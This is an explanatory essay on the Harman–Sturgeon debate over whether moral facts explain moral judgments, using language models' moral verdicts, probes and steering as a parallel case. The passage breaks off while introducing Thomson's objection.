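# The Harman–Sturgeon Debate and Trained Models: Do Moral Facts Explain Moral Judgments?

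## The question and the terms it uses

The Harman–Sturgeon debate is a dispute in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and how anyone could know them to be true. Gilbert Harman opened it in 1977 by arguing that we can explain why people think an act is wrong without assuming that it is. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts explain many things, including people's moral beliefs. The same question now arises for neural networks that give moral verdicts, and researchers can partly inspect what causes those verdicts.

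Harman's best-known example comes from *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of his book *The Nature of Morality* (1977). Someone rounds a corner and sees children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. She sees that this is wrong, much as she sees that the burning thing is a cat, without working it out from a principle. Harman counts this as an observation, meaning an immediate judgment made in response to a situation without conscious reasoning. A moral observation is a moral judgment of that kind.

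Suppose someone gives a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a description of the same scene. The description includes the children, the gasoline and the cat but no moral vocabulary. The person asks whether the children are doing anything wrong, and the model answers that they are. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but a model that answers immediately is a closer parallel to Harman's passer-by. Calling the answer a "judgment" here means only that the model produces this verdict in response to this description, and leaves open whether the model understands anything.

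The question, for both the passer-by and the model, is whether the wrongness of what the children did helps explain the judgment. This is easy to misread because, as Harman points out, "her observation" can mean what the passer-by observes, namely that the act is wrong, or her observing it, which is an event in her mind at a particular moment. The principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong may well explain why the act is wrong. The dispute is about what explains the event, which is her having that thought or, in the model's case, its producing those words.

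### Inference to the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example. Tim and Harry have had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and an acquaintance mentions that she has just seen them jogging together. Most people would conclude that they have made up. The evidence doesn't guarantee this, but a reconciliation would explain the jogging better than any alternative they can think of. Explanations are usually judged by their simplicity, generality and fit with what people already have good reason to believe. Joshua Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, requires that the hypothesis explain the evidence well enough and do so significantly better than its rivals. New information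 can also undermine the inference. If Tim and Harry turn out to be former business partners with money matters still to settle, the jogging is no longer strong evidence that they are friends again.

People use the same reasoning to infer from data that things they have never seen exist. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and two astronomers inferred an eighth planet, now called Neptune, which observers then found. In the debate, moral facts have roughly the status Neptune had before anyone had seen it. There is a reason to believe in them if the best explanation of why people judge as they do needs them. If the explanation is just as good without them, they are explanatorily idle, meaning that they add nothing to the best explanation of what is being explained.

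### Moral facts and what they rest on

A moral fact is a fact about something's moral properties, such as that an act is wrong or a person is depraved. Moral realists believe there are such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) attributes two claims to them, that moral statements purport to report facts and that at least some of those statements are true. Many realists add that moral facts do not depend on what anybody thinks.

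Nearly everyone in the debate, realist or not, accepts supervenience, the thesis that two things cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates this with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched this one in how much the manager took and by what means, the trust the customers had placed in the manager, what the money was spent on and every later consequence. On the stricter formulation, necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, then it has some base property G such that, necessarily, whatever has G has F. Without the second "necessarily", the thesis would allow one possible world in which the right act is always the one that maximizes happiness and another in which it is always the one that satisfies Kant's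 categorical imperative.

A moral fact's base facts are the non-moral facts on which it supervenes. For the burning of the cat, they include the flames, the cat's pain, and what the children knew and wanted. It is hard to say in general which facts belong in the base. If goodness is pleasantness, for example, then pleasantness is itself a moral property, and two situations that differed only in how pleasant they were would differ morally without differing non-morally. A few philosophers, including Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, also deny that the connection is as strict as the formula implies.

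Supervenience describes how moral and non-moral facts vary together but does not explain why they do. If it is true, nobody can remove the wrongness of the burning while leaving the burning exactly as it was, so no experiment on people or machines can vary the moral fact by itself.

Realists disagree about what kind of property wrongness is, and most of the disagreement depends on what "natural" means. Natural facts are usually described as the kind we learn about through scientific methods, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006). Philosophers agree on little beyond that, but this description is enough to distinguish the main positions.

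Reductive naturalists hold that each moral property is identical to a natural property that can be named in non-moral terms. Schechter gives the example of a view on which rightness is maximizing the satisfaction of preferences. On that view, for an act to be wrong is for it to satisfy preferences less than some available alternative would. The identity need not be true by definition. Water is H2O, but people used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing that. If such a reduction were correct, moral facts would help explain whatever the natural property helps explain, which is one reason Harman took the idea seriously.

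Non-reductive naturalism is often called Cornell realism, because Richard Boyd, David Brink and Sturgeon worked or studied at Cornell University. Its defenders agree that wrongness is natural and consists, in each case, of other natural properties, but they deny that any non-moral description captures it. Their favourite comparison is health. A body is healthy because of how its parts are arranged, which involves nothing supernatural, but healthy things don't all look alike, and a creature with an entirely different biology could be healthy too. Similarly, wrongness might consist of agony inflicted for amusement in the burning of the cat, and of theft and betrayed trust in the bank manager's case. If asked which natural property wrongness is, a non-reductive naturalist can simply answer "wrongness". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these philosophers reject the translation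 of moral terms into other terms. They don't claim that moral facts are independent of physical ones, though the label "non-reductive" leads some readers to think so.

Non-naturalists hold that moral properties are real but not natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* takes G. E. Moore as its model case. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that goodness is a property of its own kind, irreducible to anything else. At that stage he also thought that the right act is the one with the best outcome. On such a view, acting wrongly is bringing about less good than one could have, and no science could discover what goodness is. Schechter argues that if natural events have only natural causes, as is plausible, then non-natural moral facts cause nothing in the natural world. A judgment is a natural event, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer, so non-naturalism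 has more difficulty than other realist views in giving moral facts any part in explaining judgments.

Other philosophers reject realism, or at least its stronger forms. Error theorists hold that moral statements purport to report facts but that nothing has any of the basic moral properties, so "burning the cat is wrong" is false and "no action is wrong" is true. Expressivists hold that someone who calls the act wrong is expressing disapproval or a similar attitude rather than describing the act. Constructivists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), hold that any normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions.

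### How a language model comes to give a verdict

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

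The weights start out random. During the first and longest phase of training, a program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and checks its predictions against the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token:

penalty = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

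With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the correct token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The average penalty, which this process reduces, is the training objective. The formula has no term for right or wrong. But people write constantly about cruelty and mostly condemn it, so a network must learn a good deal about which acts they condemn to predict their writing well.

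After this phase, a network can continue text but is not yet much good at answering questions. Developers next train it on examples of good answers and then, usually, on feedback. In the best-known version, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. In other versions, an AI model compares the answers, often using a written list of principles. Moral opinions influence the language model more directly through this feedback than through the text it was first trained on. When a rater prefers the answer that condemns the burning of the cat, that preference helps determine how the model's weights change.

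The network turns input text into output probabilities by passing it through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. These vectors are the network's internal activity, or activations. Since a list of n numbers defines a point in n-dimensional space, researchers can ask whether some direction in that space corresponds to a distinction they care about. A moral representation is a pattern in the activity that tracks a moral distinction.

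Researchers can look for such a pattern with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. A researcher might collect a thousand descriptions of acts that people have labelled wrong and a thousand of acts they have labelled acceptable, run them through the model, and record the vector *h* at some layer for each. She then fits a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the first group and negative for the second, and tests the result on descriptions not used in training. If the probe sorts those correctly, the distinction can be read from the model's activations, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have found something that merely correlates with the labels, such as the presence of violent words. And because the labels are human judgments, the probe's accuracy strictly measures agreement with the people who made them.

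Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations while the model is running, replacing *h* with *h + αv*, or removes the component of *h* along *v*, and then looks at how the output changes. If pushing along the supposed direction for wrongness makes the model condemn acts it used to permit, without much changing its other behaviour, the direction probably has some part in producing the verdicts. This is evidence about a cause inside the network, but steering alone cannot show whether the wrongness of any act is a cause further back in the chain. Finding the brain activity behind the passer-by's reaction would likewise not show whether wrongness helped cause it.

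### Whether moral facts exist, and whether they explain anything

People often run these two questions together, partly because if moral facts explain some judgment, then moral facts exist. As Harman remarks, what does not exist cannot explain anything. But the existence of moral facts would not imply that they explain any judgment. Harman's own example is the average American citizen. Facts about the average citizen never explain why anyone observes what they do about a particular American, yet there are such facts, because facts about actual citizens fix them. Many non-naturalists accept that moral facts exist but cause nothing. Quasi-realists, expressivists who try to justify speaking of moral truth, also deny that moral facts are explanatory, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* treats that denial as what distinguishes them from realists.

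According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Does either moral realism or moral anti-realism explain the phenomena better*, Harman ended up accepting moral facts of a relational kind, tied to the aims and goals of the agents they concern, although readers often suppose he concluded that there are none. He thought the failure of moral facts to explain observations was a reason to take seriously what he called nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, truths or knowledge. But he also said that the extreme form of nihilism, on which morality is an illusion to be given up, does not follow automatically. His dispute with Sturgeon therefore does not exactly match the dispute between realists and their opponents, since a person can believe in moral facts and think that they depend on minds.

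The distinction also matters for the language model. Even if we could fully explain its verdict by text, feedback and weights, that would not show that burning a cat isn't wrong. The verdict could also be true without the wrongness having helped produce it, just as a program that printed "wrong" in reply to every question would give the correct answer about the cat.

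## Harman's argument that moral facts explain no observation

Harman opens *Ethics and observation* by asking whether anyone can test moral principles against what happens in the world, as physicists test theirs. His answer is mostly no, but he first concedes a good deal, which makes his argument harder to dismiss.

### What Harman concedes

Harman agrees that people test moral principles against particular cases. One such principle is that, if either five people will live and one will die, or one will live and five will die, a person should always choose the first outcome. In one case, six accident victims arrive in an emergency room, and one is so badly hurt that saving him would use all the doctor's resources and leave the other five to die. It seems right to save the five, which supports the principle. In another case, five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man with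 the right tissue type is in the hospital for routine tests. The doctor can save the five only by cutting him up. The principle implies that the doctor should do so, but surely the doctor must not, so the principle fails this test.

These are thought experiments, in which we compare a principle with our feelings about imagined examples. Harman doesn't object to ethics on that ground. Physicists do thought experiments too, comparing a hypothesis with a sense of what should happen, developed through long familiarity with a theory. But a physicist can also run a real experiment. The nearest equivalent in ethics would be to watch somebody do something and perceive that it was wrong.

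Harman grants that people make moral observations, as when a passer-by sees that children are doing wrong by setting fire to a cat with gasoline. All observation is theory-laden, meaning that what people perceive depends partly on what they already believe. The objection that the passer-by sees only flames and fur, and adds the wrongness herself, would therefore apply to nearly everything she sees. To see that children are burning a cat, she has to know that people pass through childhood, what an animal is and what gasoline does. Without such beliefs she would see only a shifting pattern of light. The concepts of a child and of burning get their content from their place in a system of beliefs, and Harman thinks the same is true of right and wrong. If an observation is any opinion that results fairly directly from perception, then some observations are moral ones. When a moral observation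 conflicts with a principle she holds, she must give one of them up, much as a scientist sometimes rejects a reading and sometimes revises the theory.

Harman thinks moral observations differ from a physicist's in what we have to assume to explain why someone made them. His complaint cannot be that moral judgments depend on upbringing, because a physicist's judgments also depend on training.

### The proton and the cat

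A cloud chamber is a sealed container of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail. A physicist testing a theory sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." Harman stipulates that this thought is as immediate as the passer-by's "That's wrong", so both are observations in his sense.

Schechter fills in the steps that lead to the physicist's thought. The proton interacts with the vapour and leaves a trail. Light bounces off the trail into the physicist's eye, impulses travel along his optic nerve, and he comes to believe that there is a proton in the chamber. The physical theory explains why the proton was there. The physicist's training also helps explain the thought, since somebody without it would see only a streak of mist. But it is reasonable to think that his training doesn't explain the thought by itself, and that there really was a proton. Harman says that if the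 physicist's psychology explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one.

The passer-by's judgment also has causes outside her head. The children pour the gasoline, light from the scene reaches her eyes, and she recognises what is going on. Harman includes all of that. He then adds her moral sensibility, perhaps a product of her upbringing, and thinks the explanation is complete. The principle about unnecessary suffering may still explain why the burning is wrong, but the difficulty is in getting from the wrongness to anything that could affect her. Set out side by side, with a double bar where Harman finds no connection, the two chains are:

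physical theory → proton → vapour trail → light reaching the eye → "There goes a proton"

moral principle → wrongness of the act ‖ the act → light reaching the eye → "That's wrong"

On Harman's account, the act's wrongness doesn't help explain the act and has no other way of affecting her eyes or brain. The truth of her judgment also seems irrelevant to explaining why she made it. In the Room 306 case, there is no event to perceive, because the person judging has only imagined the hospital.

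Harman writes "seems" and "appears" at almost every step of his argument. He has looked for a link between an act's wrongness and the judgment that it is wrong, and found none. But he hasn't shown that there couldn't be one, and Sturgeon later proposed several.

Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, illustrates why the gap matters for testing by describing a physicist whose observation would be just as useless as a test. The physicist wants to know whether the atoms of a certain gas emit protons under certain laboratory conditions. He already believes a broader principle, that they emit protons under a range of conditions including these. He sets up the apparatus, sees that the conditions hold, and on that basis alone thinks, "There goes a proton." He has not tested the hypothesis, because he has compared it with another of his own beliefs rather than with the gas.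 If Harman is right, the passer-by is always in this position. She sees that the children are causing pain for no good reason, and she judges the act wrong because of a principle she already accepts, perhaps without ever having put it into words.

### Why the argument concerns the event of observing

A defender of moral testing might object that this is too complicated. On this view, the passer-by observed that the act was wrong, and the principle about unnecessary suffering explains why it was wrong, so her observation supports the principle.

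Harman accepts this if "observation" means what she observed. The act's being wrong is evidence for the principle. But the reply assumes that the act was wrong, and a person who doubts that there are any moral facts will not grant that. The doubter will grant that the passer-by had the thought, so the argument concerns only that event. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism*, calls the event an "observing" and what is observed an "observed", adapting a distinction from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Harman claims that a moral principle never explains an observing, whereas a physical theory helps explain both why there was a proton and why the physicist thought so.

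If we assume the relevant physics, seeing a trail is evidence of a proton. Seeing the cat on fire is likewise evidence of wrongdoing if we assume the principle about suffering. According to Harman, ethics and physics differ only when we ask what supports the theory or the principle itself.

Harman considers one way an act's wrongness might help explain an observation. Suppose the children are perverse and set the cat on fire precisely because it is wrong. Then the wrongness would help explain the act, and the act would explain what reaches the passer-by's eyes. Harman replies that this is probably an illusion, since what moves the children is their belief that burning the cat is wrong. That seems correct, since children who held the belief mistakenly would presumably have done the same thing. But this leaves open why the children believe it, and whether the wrongness of such acts helps explain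 their belief. The same question arose about the passer-by. Harman's reply works only if he was right about her, so the example gives neither side much independent support.

### The premises and the conclusion

In the second chapter, Harman compresses all this into two sentences and then states the assumption that connects them. In the order of premises and conclusion, the argument is:

1. Moral facts are no part of the best explanation of any observation. (The explanatory premise.)
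2. We have evidence for claims of a certain kind only if such claims help explain what we observe. (The epistemic premise.)
3. So we have no evidence for any moral claim.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. It is about evidence, and by itself it does not show whether any moral claims are true.

The explanatory premise covers more than the cat example might suggest. As Pust points out, a moral claim would meet Harman's standard if it helped explain any observing, including one with no moral content. Harvard's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, treats even this as too narrow. If moral facts helped explain someone's belief about an imagined act, that would seem to answer Harman just as well, even though the belief is not perceptual and so is not an observation in his sense. The handout therefore takes his crucial claim to be that moral facts are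 never needed to explain any non-moral fact. This claim is more interesting but also easier to refute. A single war or revolution that somebody's depravity or injustice helped cause would refute it, whether or not anyone at the time made a moral judgment, and Sturgeon argued from cases of that sort.

The word "best" also matters, because Harman is comparing explanations of moral judgments, not just asking whether one could leave out moral facts. Somebody could explain even the physicist's thought without mentioning protons, for instance by supposing that he hallucinated the trail. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that an argument of that kind would count against physical facts as much as moral ones. They take Harman to mean that for any explanation of our beliefs that includes moral facts, some explanation without them is at least as good. On this reading, a realist has to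 show that adding moral facts makes an explanation better, not just equally good.

The epistemic premise comes from Harman's general view of inference. According to the Harvard handout, he recognised only two valid kinds, deduction and inference to the best explanation. On that view, a non-moral fact can be evidence for a moral fact only by entailing it or by being best explained by it. To reach Harman's conclusion, the handout adds a premise he leaves unstated, that no non-moral fact entails a moral fact. But most philosophers accept supervenience, and if the base facts about the burning make it impossible for the burning not to be wrong, then in one sense they entail that it is wrong. The added premise is plausible only if "entails" means that the moral fact can be deduced from the non-moral facts using only logic and the meanings of words. Some philosophers also reject Harman's general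 view of inference. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, denies that evidence always supports a claim by being explained by it.

Harman accepts that some scientific hypotheses can't be tested directly. He gives the example of certain hypotheses about black holes, which nobody can test directly because no signal comes from inside. These hypotheses are still indirectly connected with observation. Ethics troubles him because he can find no connection with observation there, even an indirect one.

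### The comparison with mathematics

Perhaps moral facts should be compared to mathematical facts rather than physical ones. Nobody perceives the number 12, and Harman says we don't even understand what it would be like to be in causal contact with it. Yet few people conclude that they have no reason to believe that 5 + 7 = 12. If moral facts are like numbers in this respect, we may not have much reason to doubt them just because they don't affect our senses.

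Harman answers that observations support mathematics indirectly, because scientists use it whenever they explain the observations that support a physical theory. For example, a proton moving at right angles to a magnetic field follows a curve whose radius is its momentum divided by the product of its charge and the strength of the field. A physicist needs that calculation to explain why a trail in the chamber bends as much as it does. Since Harman takes an observation to be evidence for whatever best explains it, the bend in the trail supports the mathematics along with the physics. By contrast, he says, we never seem to need purely moral assumptions to explain why someone made an observation.

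The word "purely" excludes assumptions about what people think is right or wrong. A historian who says a crowd rioted because it thought a tax was unjust is assuming something about the crowd, without being committed to any view on whether the tax was unjust.

The comparison also shows that Harman's epistemic premise requires only that a claim have some place in the best explanation of something we observe. Mathematics has such a place without causing anything. Harman's remarks about perception can suggest that a fact has to cause a belief before the belief counts as evidence for it, but arithmetic would fail that standard. So a moral realist has to find an explanation that would be worse if it left out wrongness, but she doesn't have to show that wrongness acts on the retina.

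In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane warns against concluding more than this from the contrast. He argues that philosophers have confused the challenge of justifying our beliefs about a subject with the challenge of explaining how those beliefs come to be reliable. The usefulness of mathematics in physics is relevant to the first challenge, but it doesn't obviously explain how people came to hold mostly true beliefs about numbers without ever being in contact with them. Mathematics may be no better off than ethics on the second challenge.

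### Why Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts

The reconstruction in the Harvard handout includes a further step, from the lack of evidence for any moral facts to the conclusion that there are none. Harman doesn't take that step, and it is doubtful, since many things are true even though people have no evidence for them. For example, Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on the day he died, but there is no evidence today for either.

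Harman takes nihilism seriously and distinguishes two forms of it. Extreme nihilism holds that nothing is ever wrong, not even slavery or Hitler's extermination camps, and that we should abandon morality as an atheist abandons religion. Harman finds this hard to accept but doesn't regard that as a refutation, remarking that people once found it hard to believe that the earth was round.

The moderate nihilist is an expressivist, or thinks that moral judgments work like commands, and so thinks it is a mistake to expect them to explain observations, just as it would be a mistake to expect the exclamation "Alas!" to explain something. On this view, people can still condemn slavery, but the view conflicts with how they talk. Someone who agrees that a kidnapping was wrong will say "That's true!", and people say they know they shouldn't break a promise even while they are tempted to.

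Harman would prefer to avoid both forms, so he returns to the argument and finds that its epistemic premise is too strong as stated. It implies that nobody could have evidence about the average American citizen, yet anyone can get such evidence by averaging facts about actual citizens. The premise therefore needs an exception for facts that we can reduce, by definition or otherwise, to facts that explain observations. If moral facts can be reduced in this way, the argument does not apply to them, and Harman spends much of the second chapter considering whether they can.

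Harman also compares moral facts with colours. Scientists might explain colour perception entirely by the surfaces of objects, the properties of light and the observer's nervous system. This would show that facts about colour are nothing over and above those other facts, not that nothing is coloured. No one can say exactly how to carry out this reduction, but Harman thinks we are entitled to believe in colours anyway, because we go on using them in explanations. For example, we say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, and the same explanation in terms of surfaces and wavelengths would be far more complicated.

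Moral facts seem to Harman to have neither advantage. As far as he can see, wrongness can't be defined precisely the way the average citizen can. He also sees no practical point in explaining a moral observation by what is actually right or wrong, because it always seems more accurate to mention the observer's moral views. That last claim is open to question, since people often say things like "They rebelled because the regime was unjust." But it is the basis for his conclusion at the end of the chapter that it "remains problematic" whether we have any reason to suppose that there are moral facts.

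Harman makes this argument in the second of the thirteen chapters of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). By the later chapters he has accepted relational moral facts and says that there is "empirical evidence" for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-realism vs. Realism* treats the argument as a challenge to anyone who says that depravity or injustice explains what happened. On this reading, they must explain how the depravity or injustice is related to the non-moral facts that already seem to explain the same thing, how people could know about such moral facts, and why people should care about them when deciding what to do. Harman suspected that somebody could provide such an account.

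## Sturgeon's reply and the counterfactual test

In "Moral Explanations" (1985), Nicholas Sturgeon attacks Harman's premise that moral facts are no part of the best explanation of any observation. He points out that people explain events by moral facts all the time, and argues that any reason Harman has given to distrust these explanations would count equally against explanations in physics. Sturgeon restated the argument in "Moral Explanations Defended", a chapter in Dreier's *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory* (2006).

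Sturgeon first argues that Harman must deny that Hitler's depravity contributed to his crimes at all, although most people would say without hesitation that it did. If the depravity helped cause the crimes, and reading about the crimes leads someone to think, "What a depraved man," then the depravity helped cause the thought. A moral fact would then have helped explain a moral judgment, which is what Harman denies.

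### Hitler, Woodworth and slavery

Sturgeon holds that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews partly because he was morally depraved. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Sturgeon's essay, a Hitler who was not depraved would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led to the orders. Sturgeon admits that his argument relies on a moral assumption, that nobody would start a world war and order millions of deaths without being depraved, but few people would dispute it.

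Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, reports Brian Leiter's objection that this explanation only restates what needs explaining. But depravity is a trait of character, which a person can have before doing anything terrible and which shows in other conduct too. "Depraved" therefore means more than "having committed such crimes", and the explanation is informative, though much less detailed than a biographer would want.

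Sturgeon's second example comes from the historian Bernard DeVoto. In the winter of 1846–47, snow trapped the Donner Party, a group of emigrants bound for California, in the Sierra Nevada. A naval officer named Woodworth was supposed to lead a rescue. He attended to his own comfort instead of organising an effective search, and many people died who might have been saved. DeVoto's explanation is that Woodworth "was just no damned good". Sturgeon accepts this explanation and adds that DeVoto believes it partly because Woodworth was in fact no good.

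Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of course notes, describes Woodworth as vain, indecisive, unwilling to follow through on his commitments and indifferent to the people he was supposed to help. Harman could say that these traits explain the failed rescue and that "he was a bad person" adds nothing. Sturgeon answers that having these traits is what made Woodworth a bad person, so anyone who cites them is already citing his badness. He doesn't regard this as true by definition. The notes compare it to the claim that water is H2O, which people had to discover and which could have turned out false.

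The slavery example concerns a whole society's moral beliefs. Slavery is very old and existed throughout the New World, but vigorous and widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon suggests that opposition arose then and there because slavery in British and French America, and later in the United States, was much worse than earlier forms of slavery and slavery in Latin America.

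This is the most open to historical challenge of the three, since historians dispute the comparison with Latin America. But unlike the others, it links differences in how bad slavery was across times and places to where and when people began to oppose it. If the comparison is correct, someone who explained the abolitionists' views only by their upbringing would still have to explain why so many people had that upbringing at that time and place.

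### The counterfactual test

To decide whether a moral fact matters to such an explanation, Sturgeon starts from a principle about irrelevance. If an assumption is "completely irrelevant to the explanation of a certain fact", he writes, then the fact would have obtained even if the assumption had been false, and we could have explained it just as well. It follows that if a moral judgment might not have occurred without the moral fact, then the moral fact is relevant to explaining the judgment.

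A moral fact passes the test if the judgment depends on it in this way. Failing the test is evidence, but not proof, that the fact is irrelevant to explaining the judgment. For example, if a second arsonist was waiting to set fire to a house, the house would have burned down without the first arsonist, but the first arsonist's fire still burned it down.

The result also depends on how we imagine the moral fact not holding. Sturgeon distinguishes two ways, which we can call the ordinary reading and the fixed-facts reading.

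On the ordinary reading, which Sturgeon thinks is more natural, we imagine a situation in which what the children did would not have been wrong. By supervenience, the children must then be doing something else. They might be stroking the cat or, in Cline's version, pouring water on it to clean its fur. The passer-by would have seen this and would not have thought, "That's wrong." Her judgment therefore depends on the wrongness of the act, so the wrongness passes the counterfactual test.

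The test doesn't always give this result. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe someone who hates children and thinks that any who are having fun must be up to no good. That person would have condemned these children whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of the act plays no part in explaining the judgment. The result can also depend on which innocent situation we imagine. If the children had been burning a lifelike toy, the passer-by might have condemned them anyway. But Sturgeon only needs to claim that the passer-by might well not have judged the act wrong, and that is surely true of an ordinary observer.

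On the fixed-facts reading, we keep every non-moral fact and remove only the wrongness. The children still pour the gasoline, the cat still suffers, and they still do it for fun, but it isn't wrong. Anyone who accepts supervenience and thinks the actual burning wrong will regard this as impossible. We can still make sense of it by supposing that our moral beliefs are badly mistaken and that cruelty of this kind was never wrong. In that case the passer-by would have had the same perception and upbringing and thought the same thing, so the wrongness fails the counterfactual test.

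The same is true of the other examples. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have had a different character and would not have given the orders. If he had had exactly the same psychology but it somehow did not amount to depravity, he would still have given them.

### Protons and the charge of begging the question

Harman's argument works only if protons pass the counterfactual test and wrongness fails it. On the ordinary reading of the test, protons do pass. If no proton had gone through the cloud chamber, there would have been no vapour trail, and the physicist would not have thought, "There goes a proton." We have to rely on physics to say what would have happened without the proton.

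On the fixed-facts reading, we keep the trail and remove the proton by supposing that the physicist's theory is badly mistaken and that trails of this kind don't indicate protons. Given the same trail and the same training, the physicist would still have thought, "There goes a proton," so the proton fails the test too.

| Judgment | Ordinary reading | Fixed-facts reading |
|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong" | The judgment changes, so wrongness passes | The judgment stays, so wrongness fails |
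| "There goes a proton" | The judgment changes, so the proton passes | The judgment stays, so the proton fails |

Harman gets a contrast between the two cases only by using the ordinary reading for the proton and the fixed-facts reading for the cat. As Cline puts it, Harman has to assume that the physicist's theory is roughly true and the passer-by's moral views are roughly false. A moral sceptic will accept both assumptions, but Harman was supposed to give everyone else a reason for doubt. Sturgeon concludes that Harman has assumed moral scepticism from the start.

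Sturgeon also explains why Harman's account of the cat case is tempting. If we want the explanation of a judgment that is least likely to be mistaken, we should mention only the observer's psychology and what she saw. But by that standard, we should also leave the proton out of our explanation of the physicist's thought. We include the proton because we trust the physics and want to fit his thought into a wider picture of the world. Anyone who trusts the main parts of ordinary morality can include wrongness in explaining the observer's judgment for the same reasons.

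Viggiano reports that Sturgeon thinks there is no neutral standpoint in ethics or in physics, so a critic cannot settle the matter without relying on some moral beliefs. In both fields, we can only use the best theory we have. If we had some other reason to distrust our moral beliefs, we would also have reason to distrust moral explanations. Sturgeon thinks the only such reason with independent weight is the difficulty of settling moral disagreements, and that argument is not specifically about explanation.

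The charge succeeds against the contrast as Harman first drew it, but ethics and physics differ in one respect. If the trail appeared without a proton, something else must have caused it, and a physicist could look for that cause. By contrast, the fire, the cat's pain and the passer-by's shock seem to keep all their causes even if we suppose that burning the cat wasn't wrong. Sturgeon can answer that this seems so only to someone who already thinks that wrongness causes nothing, but the difference still needs explaining.

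Viggiano finds a related difference in the evidence. The trail is evidence of a proton because a proton caused it. The cat's agony is evidence of wrongness because it is part of what makes the act wrong, not because the wrongness caused it. A critic can accept Sturgeon's point that all observation relies on background theory and still ask why the proton explains the trail, whereas the agony helps explain the wrongness.

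But as Viggiano also notices, the Hitler example avoids this problem. People inferred Hitler's depravity from his crimes, which they took to be its effects, much as a physicist infers a proton from a trail. They didn't examine the traits that his depravity consisted in. Harman's favourite example is therefore the hardest kind for a realist, and judgments of character are much closer to judgments in physics.

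### Barometers and dependence

Even on the ordinary reading, passing the test may not show that wrongness explains anything. When a barometer's needle falls a few hours before a storm, it seems true that if the needle had not fallen, there would have been no storm, because the air pressure would have had to stay high. But the needle's fall doesn't explain the storm, since the fall in pressure explains both.

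A critic can say the same about the cat. If the act had not been wrong, the children would have been doing something less cruel, and the passer-by would not have objected. On this view, the cruelty corresponds to the air pressure. It both makes the act wrong and produces her judgment, while the wrongness contributes no more than the needle does.

We can test whether a barometer's needle causes storms by jamming it while the pressure falls. The storm will come anyway, which shows that the needle doesn't cause it. The equivalent test for wrongness would remove the wrongness while keeping the cruelty, which supervenience rules out. So neither realists nor their critics can use this test to show whether wrongness has effects of its own.

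Sturgeon acknowledges this difficulty in a note to "Moral Explanations". He says that the test needs qualifying and that we shouldn't rely on it when two effects share a single cause, as with the barometer and the storm, or when the counterfactual works backwards, so that we have to say, "If this had not happened, that would have had to be because something else did not happen." He counts working back to what a thing consists of as well as to its causes. Suppose an athlete wins five events in one day. It may be true that if she had not won five, that would have had to be because she lost a particular race, but her winning five doesn't explain why she won that race. Sturgeon maintains that none of his own examples is of either sort.

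Sturgeon may not be entitled to say so. In the Dreier collection, he says that what the children did would have had to be less cruel and pointless not to be wrong. That sounds like reasoning back to what the wrongness consists of.

The best defence of Sturgeon's test is that we often, and legitimately, imagine a thing being different by imagining a difference in what it consists of. If the soup had been cooler, it would not have burned her tongue. Imagining cooler soup means imagining soup whose molecules move more slowly on average, yet nobody concludes that the soup's heat did not burn her. Sturgeon's counterfactuals are good evidence if wrongness is related to cruelty as heat is to moving molecules, but worthless if it is related to cruelty as a barometer's needle is to air pressure. The counterfactual comes out true in both cases, so we can't use the test to determine which relation holds.

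### How Thomson and Zangwill press the objection

Judith Jarvis Thomson makes this objection in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a book she wrote with Harman. In one example, Alice gives Bert a banana, and an observer believes that her act was just. Thomson suggests that we can explain the belief by the fact that Alice kept her word when doing so required a big sacrifice and she could have got away with breaking it. Even if the observer would not have thought the act just had it been unjust, Thomson thinks this doesn't show that the act's justice influenced the observer.

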